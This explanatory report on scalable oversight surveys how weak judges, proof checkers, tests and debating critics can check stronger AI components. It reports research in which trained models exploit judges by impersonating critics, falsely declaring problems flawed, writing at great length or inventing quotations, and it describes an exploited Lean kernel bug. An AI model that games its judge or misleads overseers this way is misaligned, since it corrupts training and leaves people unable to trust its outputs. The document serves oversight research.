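Developers use judges to train components as well as to sort answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward for each attempt is a judge's score. If the judge has a weakness, the component tends to learn to exploit it during training.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on human approval can teach a model to produce answers that are more convincing without being more correct.

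In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a weak controller. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that and rose to about 73 percent, so a judge can train a component past its own level. The model's accuracy then fell while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

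By 30 percent of the way through training, about nine in ten of the component's answers contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The component also declared problems flawed and used an authoritative tone. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Without an answer key, the developers would have seen only the rising scores and wouldn't have known when to stop. (The paper's main subject is a remedy in which a second player criticises each answer.)

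When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fifty words, the component learned to exploit it sooner. They describe the problem as worst when the judge is weaker than the component. But weakening the judge both makes it worse in absolute terms and widens the gap between it and the component.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training components of two sizes against a range of judges on grade-school mathematics. The next table shows results for the smaller component, which has half a billion parameters and solved a third of the problems before training.

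| Judge | Size compared with the component | Wrong answers accepted before training | After 100 to 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 times | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6 times | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 times | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 times | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15 times | 27% | 89% |

These figures count against the sufficiency claim. Even the smallest judge could solve about 60 percent of the problems, far more than the component, yet it accepted nearly every wrong answer. The best judge accepted almost half. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge approved a solution by the larger component that correctly set out a sum of 5, 8 and 28 pictures and then gave the total as 31. The judges answered only "yes" or "no" without reasoning first, so judges that work through the problem might do considerably better.

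The quality of the judge seemed to matter more than its lead over the component. A judge with 3 billion parameters had a larger lead over the small component than the 7-billion judge had over a component with 1.5 billion. Yet half of the errors that the judge could still catch were getting through after only about 26 steps with the small component, compared with about 90 with the larger one. Wang cautions that 12 combinations of judge and component are too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of its lead. Only one judge was smaller than its component, and it was about equally good at the problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable than their components. A 2025 study by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, which Wang cites, similarly found that the judge's size mattered most in creative writing, even when the judge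 was far larger than the component.

Judges that reason before they answer are harder to exploit, but components can still exploit them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a stronger reference judge rated components trained with reasoning judges much better than those trained with non-reasoning judges. The components got these ratings partly by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also scored well on a popular benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

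### Making the judge answer first

A company that never trains its coding model can run into the same problem by asking for more attempts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judge them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge could choose from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent. The extra attempts mostly gave the judge more chances to wrongly approve a program.

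In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems and learned from its own verdicts on the answers. It answered without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy at about 20 percent. Training raised the share of its own answers that it approved from 72 to 94 percent, but its accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3-14B, a larger model that had no part in the training, accepted 77 percent of the trained model's wrong answers, and three judges from different developers unanimously accepted 55 percent.

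Qwen3-4B could solve 93 percent of the same problems when it worked them out as a judge, so it could have caught nearly all the errors, but it didn't. Telling it to recompute the answer before giving a verdict made little difference, and it still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was given, it accepted about 1 percent.

This works because a judge that reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the problems the component got wrong. For Qwen3-4B, that limit was about 7 percent.

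The comparison of instructions used only 128 questions. In a later experiment with Gemma models, the judge that solved the problem itself could also use up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could use 256, so some of the improvement there may have come from being able to reason at greater length.

The method helps only a judge that can do the task. A judge that solves 30 percent of the problems may accept up to 70 percent of the wrong answers without breaking the limit, and it will reject most of the correct ones. In the programming experiment, writing a solution first reduced the excess approval of a judge with 8 billion parameters from 38 to 23 points, but raised that of a judge with 1.7 billion from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong. The detection claim is most plausible here, though the judge needs to be able to solve the problem and doesn't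 necessarily need to be more capable than the component.

The payments company's controller can't repair most payment faults, so it can't write a reliable patch to compare with the coding model's. Two correct patches rarely look alike anyway. The controller may still be able to answer a smaller question, such as which invoice numbers a subscriber's January and February payments carry. If it looks them up in the billing records before reading the coding model's explanation, it will find that both payments carry the same number, which contradicts the explanation's claim that there are two.

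## Checks that need little intelligence: proofs, tests and certificates

Looking up two invoice numbers takes no skill with payment software, and a persuasive explanation from the coding model doesn't change the records. For some tasks, a check this simple can cover the whole answer. To show that a 600-digit number isn't prime, for example, a component can supply two smaller factors, and the controller only has to multiply them. This takes almost no ability, even if finding the factors took a great deal. Computer scientists call such supporting information a certificate.

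Multiplying the proposed factors together exposes a wrong answer just as reliably when a more capable component produced it. The judges in *Variation in Verification*, by contrast, missed far more of the errors that stronger models made.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, because each of the million entries in the product requires 1,000. A controller that gives this job to an untrusted component could catch any error by repeating the calculation, but that would take as much computation as doing the job itself.

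In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that takes much less computation. Let A and B be the two matrices and C the component's answer. The controller generates a list r of 1,000 random zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is the true product, the two final lists are identical, so the controller rejects C if they differ. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes at most a million multiplications, so one trial takes about 3 million.

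For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the component returns 51 for the last entry.

| Random list r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

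Half of the possible lists expose the error in this example, and at least half do whenever C is wrong. Suppose a row of C has an error in column 7, for example, and every coin toss except the seventh is fixed. Changing the seventh number from 0 to 1 then changes the gap between the two results for that row by the size of the error. The gap can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two values exposes the error.

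A wrong answer therefore survives 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. The trials take 60 million multiplications, 6 percent of the number the schoolbook method uses. Faster ways to multiply matrices narrow this gap, but checking still takes less computation when the matrices are large. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a new method in which the amount of computation grows as the matrix size to the power of 9/4, while the computation for the check grows only as the square.

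Because correct answers always pass, 20 successful trials multiply the odds that an answer is correct by more than a million. In the earlier example, the model that judged mathematics answers multiplied those odds by less than 3.

The one-in-a-million limit also holds if the component uses the details of the method to search for a wrong matrix that will pass, provided that it returns C before the controller tosses the coins. If r = (1, 0) were predictable in the small example, the component could put any values in the second column of C and still pass.

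### Questioning a more capable prover

Many claims have no obvious certificate. A completed Sudoku grid shows that a puzzle has a solution, but there is no obviously short way to show that a puzzle has none. Interactive proofs let the verifier check many such claims by questioning another party, called the prover, which may have unlimited ability and may lie.

Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend is right every time. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost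 certain that the colours differ, even though they can't see the difference.

The sum-check protocol applies the same idea to very long sums. A puzzle with 30 yes-or-no choices has more than a billion combinations. It can be written as a formula that equals 1 for every combination that solves the puzzle and 0 for every other, so the puzzle has no solution if all these values add up to 0. The verifier can check the total in 30 rounds of questions, without adding up a billion values.

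For example, when x and y can each be 0 or 1, the expression 3x + 2xy + y takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 10. A dishonest prover claims the total is 11.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of y, written as a formula in x. The true answer is 8x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 10, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 9x + 1 instead, whose values add up to 11.
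2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 46, and the true one gives 41, so the prover now has to defend 46.
3. The verifier asks for the original expression with x set to 5, as a formula in y. The true answer is 11y + 15, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 41. To reach 46, the prover lies again and sends 16y + 15.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, for which the prover's formula gives 127. It then puts x = 5 and y = 7 into the original expression, gets 92, and rejects the claim.

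Each lie forces the prover to tell another, until the verifier reaches one that it can check directly. The prover escapes detection only if a random number falls where the false formula and the true one agree. Two different straight lines agree at one point at most, so with 30 variables, straight-line formulas and random numbers drawn from a trillion possibilities, the chance of escape is at most 30 in a trillion. Curves can meet at more points, so the verifier draws from a larger range for those.

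By extending this method, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 exactly how much a verifier can check by asking questions. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, says that two sets of yes-or-no questions are the same. IP contains the questions whose "yes" answers a prover can demonstrate to a verifier with random choices and limited time. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Limited" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

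PSPACE includes questions such as which player can force a win in a chess-like game with a cap on the number of moves. The verifier may be far too weak to calculate the answer, but a sufficiently powerful prover can convince it of the right answer and has almost no chance of convincing it of a wrong one. The detection claim is therefore false for questions like these, however large the capability gap.

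In *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, Thaler (2022) gives the example of a phone monitoring a powerful but untrusted supercomputer. He adds that a naive implementation of the early theory would have taken the prover trillions of years, even for very short computations. Researchers have reduced the prover's work enormously, but proving an answer still takes more work than producing the answer alone.

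A controller can rely on such a guarantee only if somebody has stated the claim formally, the verifier works correctly, and the component is able to supply the proof. "This patch stops the double charges" is not yet a formal claim. (Debate, in which models argue in front of a judge, is an attempt to extend interactive proofs to claims in ordinary language.)

### Proof assistants

Mathematicians can meet these conditions with a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the most popular. Its small core program, the kernel, only checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The software or model that finds the proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this design a natural fit for AI.

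Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work to write. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. The formal proof was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

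No person could read all of that closely, but the kernel can check it, given a large computer. Anthropic asked the person who writes Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, to examine the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the blogger's own machine ran out of memory and that the check succeeded only on a borrowed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

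### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 open mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

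About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is weak evidence that Lean works, because all three were withdrawn over a single error, and with more than half of the collection lacking code, that error could easily have been in an unformalised manuscript by chance. The better reason for trusting the formalised results is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

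That assurance covers only the theorem stated in the code, which may not be the one in the manuscript. Xena counted 290 results with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them the code didn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result.

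Small errors in a statement can also change its meaning. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The Lean version uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and people would notice the failure. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, it would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a short, valid proof of it.

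People who know both Lean and the mathematics have to look for such mistakes, and the work this takes varies enormously. One of OpenAI's strongest results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. The result rules out zeros of the function in part of the region where they might have been. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery.

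The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is at the other extreme. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of it. Understanding the statement alone requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which aren't in the standard library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the catalogue, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a wrong entry in the catalogue would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but a proof is weaker evidence against errors that make the theorem easier.

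Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena reported that nobody had yet checked many of the manuscripts systematically, though its author had no reason to expect failures.

### When the verifier has a fault

The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying that it exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. The developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

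The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking them with a program called comparator. A trusted party first writes the statement to be proved in a file. The untrusted party then submits a proof, and comparator confirms that it proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted assumptions and passes several independently written proof-checking kernels. This is Lean's strictest checking procedure, but even it has been vulnerable in the past.

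Independent kernels help because an invalid proof has to exploit a fault in every one of them to be accepted. In this case, another kernel, nanoda, didn't share the bug. But it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains.

The episode shows that Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't make it certain, especially when a very capable component makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes. It also shows that a proof checker can be easier to repair than a language model used as a judge, which has no single faulty line to correct when it accepts persuasive wrong answers. Once someone had found the fault, the developers could locate it in a small program, fix it and recheck old proofs with the new version.

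### Software tests sample behaviour

The payments company's test suite is just as mechanical as a proof kernel, but it provides much weaker evidence. It runs the patch on particular inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a pass covers only those inputs.

Suppose a fault affects one payment in 10,000, and the company tests 1,000 payments chosen at random. The chance that every test passes is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. Freivalds' test also uses random samples, but each trial combines about half of the columns, so it has at least an even chance of detecting a single wrong entry among a million. Ordinary software has no similar structure that would make a rare fault show up in half of the possible tests. The 90 percent figure also assumes that the patch behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

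Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of software faults that people screened for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI audited some of the benchmark's tests and found that many rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some of the problems had also appeared in models' training data, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value.

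These two problems can make each other worse. For example, a test might require the charge's identifier to be in a field whose name the instructions never mention. A sound repair that used another name would fail, but a model that remembered the original repair would pass. Wrongly rejecting an answer usually just leads to another attempt, but if a test rejects nearly every sound repair, a retry loop starts to select for answers that happen to meet the test's accidental requirements.

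Proof can sometimes replace testing for software too. de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a file-compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

### What the specification leaves out

"Correct" here means that the program meets its specification, a formal statement of what it should do. An obvious specification for a compression library is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged would also meet this specification. The flaw is fairly easy to spot in this case, since most people would soon notice that the files weren't getting smaller.

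The payments company could ask for a proof that no purchase leads to two charges. A program that never charges anyone would satisfy this requirement, so the company would have to add that every completed purchase leads to one charge. It would also have to define a purchase. If two identical train tickets bought on the same day count as one purchase, a patch that loses the second payment meets the specification and is provably correct.

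The proof also relies on assumptions about the bank, which the company's software doesn't control. Suppose the specification assumes that the bank always recognises a repeated identifier, but the bank deletes identifiers after 24 hours. If an outage delays a retry by longer than that, the customer pays twice, although the proof contains no mistake.

A weak controller can run the kernel, but it may not notice any of this. It could ask the coding model to write the specification, but the model would then be setting the standard for its own work. Comparator guards against this by requiring a statement from a trusted source. Likewise, in Lean Eval, Lean's benchmark for formal mathematics, the people who contribute problems write the trusted statements, and comparator alone determines whether a submitted proof counts.

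Writing or checking a specification doesn't necessarily require more capability than the component has. A mathematician who could never prove Fermat's Last Theorem can still notice that the two-line statement allows zero. An engineer who has read the bank's documentation may know about the 24-hour limit even if the coding model is far better at programming. But the 5,600 lines of definitions in Axiom's theorem take much more expertise to write or check, and some goals are even harder to formalise. Dalrymple's open agency architecture, for instance, would need a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable.

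The controller can test the specification itself for some omissions. It can ask whether a program that charges nobody would pass, or go through past complaints and check that the specification forbids what happened in each. Neither check would reveal the bank's 24-hour limit unless someone had already complained about it.

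## Having capable components check one another

The payments company's controller is unlikely to discover by itself that the bank deletes identifiers after 24 hours. Another strong model might, especially if it has read the bank's documentation. The controller can give that model the patch and ask for the most serious fault in it. The controller then has to decide whether the reported fault is real, instead of finding one itself.

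That can still be difficult. Critics make mistakes and object to sound work, and the coding model will probably have an answer to whatever the critic reports. The controller then has to decide which model is right, when both know more about payment software than it does.

### How a debate narrows

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to settle such disagreements. Two models play a zero-sum game in which each answers a question and then they take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving and colleagues had in mind a person supervising a model's training, but a weak controller can also be the judge.

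Suppose the question is whether the patch can ever charge a customer twice. The coding model answers that it can't, because every retry carries the same identifier and the bank ignores repeats. The critic replies that an outage might delay a retry by more than a day, by which time the bank will have deleted the identifier. The coding model says the bank keeps identifiers permanently, and the critic cites the page of the bank's documentation that gives the 24-hour limit. The controller can now settle the dispute by looking up one sentence instead of analyzing 400 lines of code.

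A debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything about the two places. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of answering Bob, she would have lost by conceding that Bali was better than Alaska. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

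In theory, a judge can settle very large questions this way. Suppose a judge can test whether one number is prime but can't test a million. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a dishonest model claims there are 78,499. It must also give a count for each half of the range, and since the two counts must add up to its total, at least one is false. The opponent points to a half with a false count, the first model divides that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds only one number is left for the judge to test. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, too many for any computer to go through, takes 100 rounds.

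Irving and colleagues prove that if both models play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle every question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs with a single prover can settle. A judge who hears one statement and no reply can settle only questions whose answers come with a certificate the judge can check, and each additional reply lets the judge settle harder questions.

This theorem also contradicts the detection claim if taken literally, but Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". The theorem assumes perfect play, so the opponent always knows which half of the range contains the lie, and it requires a judge who is never wrong about the final point. They suggest that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but leave open whether people meet it.

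"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which a judge had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the judge was right 88.9 percent of the time. However, this judge only lacked information, and it didn't have to follow an argument that was too hard for it.

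### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The opponent in a debate can't always tell which part of an argument is false. An argument is "obfuscated" if it breaks an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can locate the mistake. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after she and Christiano had run debates between people. Most of the questions were about simple but counterintuitive physics, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

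A quick test can show that a 600-digit product of two large primes isn't itself prime, but no ordinary computer can find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest model tells an honest one that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Both models can determine that at least one of the ten claims is false, but neither can identify which. The honest model has to guess which claim to challenge, and it may pick a true one.

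In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest model can win with modest computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the models must write out a complete argument that a person could check at every step. For a large patch, that would mean documenting how and why every line works.

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate short. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a subclaim, say whether its probability is too high or too low, and continue the debate on that subclaim.

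A simplified version of the scoring shows why obfuscation stops paying. If the prover calls a probability p too low, it gains 1 − p when the subclaim is true and loses p when it is false. In the example with ten ranges, suppose only one contains a factor and the estimator gives each claim a probability of 0.9. A prover that can't locate the factor gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains

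0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

An honest prover that knows all its subclaims are true can gain reward from the estimator's doubts, but only if its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being false, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being false, for some fairly small number ρ. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all 50 of its steps has a ρ of 50. The reward an honest prover can count on shrinks by a factor of ρ with each round, so long and fragile arguments earn almost nothing even when they are true.

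The protocol therefore rejects some correct work, which is safer for oversight than accepting incorrect work. (A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.) The estimator also needs somewhat more computation than the prover, so the protocol can work with a weak judge but still needs a capable critic.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Early experiments with language models gave mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains on tasks where the judge saw everything, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. So some of the benefit probably came from giving the judge access to evidence. Both teams compared debate with "consultancy",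 in which the judge hears a single model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse under consultancy when the single model had to defend a wrong answer half the time. That setup makes consultancy look weaker than it would be in ordinary use.

Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap. In their experiments, one model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a critic using the same model was free to agree or disagree. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's score, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in debates where its verdict was correct.

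| Solver and critic | Judge | Tasks each solves alone | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | −1.6 to +1.4 | 31% |
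| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |

The first two pairs worked on visual logic puzzles and the others on programming problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, yet its critic helped it a great deal, mostly by giving it specific reasons to reject wrong solutions. Qwen3-4B was only 13 points behind its critic and gained nothing. A judge closer to its critic in capability was therefore not always better at using good criticism.

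The pairs that gained met two other conditions. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written. There were only five pairs, and both conditions held or failed together in each, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

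Wherever the critic helped, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. With a critic's help, a weak controller can apparently detect errors about as well as the critic, but not much better. It doesn't need a long debate to do this, since judges who saw only the first criticism reached the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts in science and technology, with one assigned to defend a true statement and the other a false one. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while people who heard a single adviser stayed near 50 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent,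 Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

The human result is weaker than it looks because the group that saw debates started ten points below the group with a single adviser, so part of its improvement may just be a return to the average. The poor results for AI judges may be partly due to the rules. Carro and colleagues always gave the judge a skilled argument for the false answer, whereas Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a correct solution. For the payments company, this is a reason to ask the critic for its own assessment instead of ordering it to object.

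### Training against a critic

Criticism can also protect a judge from being exploited during training. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a mathematics model with a judge. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell as it exploited the judge. When they trained the model as both solver and critic, giving the critic whatever share of the reward the solver failed to win, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

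Letting the solver reply to the critic recovered most of the accuracy lost by weakening the judge. But the critic also exploited the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at great length, and it invented quotations when the judge was weakened. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left less room to explain subtle errors.

In another of their tests, the critic was trained using the correct answers as a signal. It learned to classify solutions accurately, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. A critic may therefore find a fault and still fail to get the controller to act on it.

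### Asking the experts to agree

If a weak judge can't follow an argument between experts, the experts could try to settle it themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two strong models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and either could change its position. A weaker judge then gave the final answer. The test used 620 questions on which the two strong models had disagreed and exactly one had been right.

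| Source of the answer | Correct, in percent |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Judge after a debate with fixed positions | 49.2 |
| Judge after reading two separate arguments | 57.0 |
| Judge after the experts tried to agree | 62.1 |
| Stronger expert alone | 64.6 |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise the new method's lead of almost 13 points over debate. But debate was a very weak baseline, since a judge who picked at random between the experts' two answers would have scored 50 percent. A controller that knew which expert was stronger would have done slightly better than the new method by always trusting that expert.

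The experts nearly always agreed, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it did almost no judging. The method may therefore be a good way to get answers from strong components, but it provides very little oversight of them. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are honest. If the coding model persuades the critic that the bank keeps identifiers permanently, the controller will accept that too.

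### Critics that miss the same faults

Adding critics helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each critic misses 20 percent of faults. If three critics make their mistakes independently, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of faults. If they make identical mistakes, all three miss the same 20 percent, so the second and third add nothing.

Adding critics also increases false alarms. If three independent critics each wrongly object to 10 percent of sound patches, and one objection is enough to reject a patch, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 percent of sound patches get through. Requiring two objections reduces false alarms but misses more faults.

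| Critics and rule | Faults missed | Sound patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 20% | 10% |
| Three independent critics, one objection is enough | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Three independent critics, two objections needed | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three identical critics, either rule | 20% | 10% |

Real critics fall somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose every critic misses the same tenth of the faults, and each independently misses a ninth of the rest. Each critic then misses 20 percent of all faults. Three critics together miss 10.1 percent, and a hundred would still miss 10 percent. A controller that assumed the critics were independent would estimate that three together miss less than 1 percent.

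Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91 percent, they show half of the possible excess agreement:

(91 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.5

Goel and colleagues used a version of this measure that also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers.

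Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51 percent against 41 percent. The preference for similar models remained after adjustment for accuracy, and it appeared in all nine judges.

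These models are old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing code. But if the trend continues, a company that picks the three most capable models as critics may be picking three that miss the same errors. A less capable critic from another developer could then be more useful than the third of these models, as long as it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of human and AI judges. Groups of people voted correctly 62.5 percent of the time after a debate, up from 43.1 percent before it. Panels of AI judges improved much less, and seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly better than three. The copies were instructed to hold particular beliefs, about half of them false, so their low scores matter less than how they influenced one another.

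Discussion among identical models mostly produced conformity. In panels of three, outvoted judges switched answers 25.8 percent of the time when they had been right and 17.7 percent of the time when they had been wrong. Forcing a panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. But in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. A controller with several copies of one critic should therefore collect each copy's verdict before showing it the others'.

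However, copies of one model don't have to make the same mistakes. Naik and colleagues improved a small proof judge by combining twelve different prompts to the same model, so different instructions can evidently expose different errors. The company can measure how much its critics' mistakes overlap by giving them patches with known faults and counting the faults they all miss.

### How oversight changes with the capability gap

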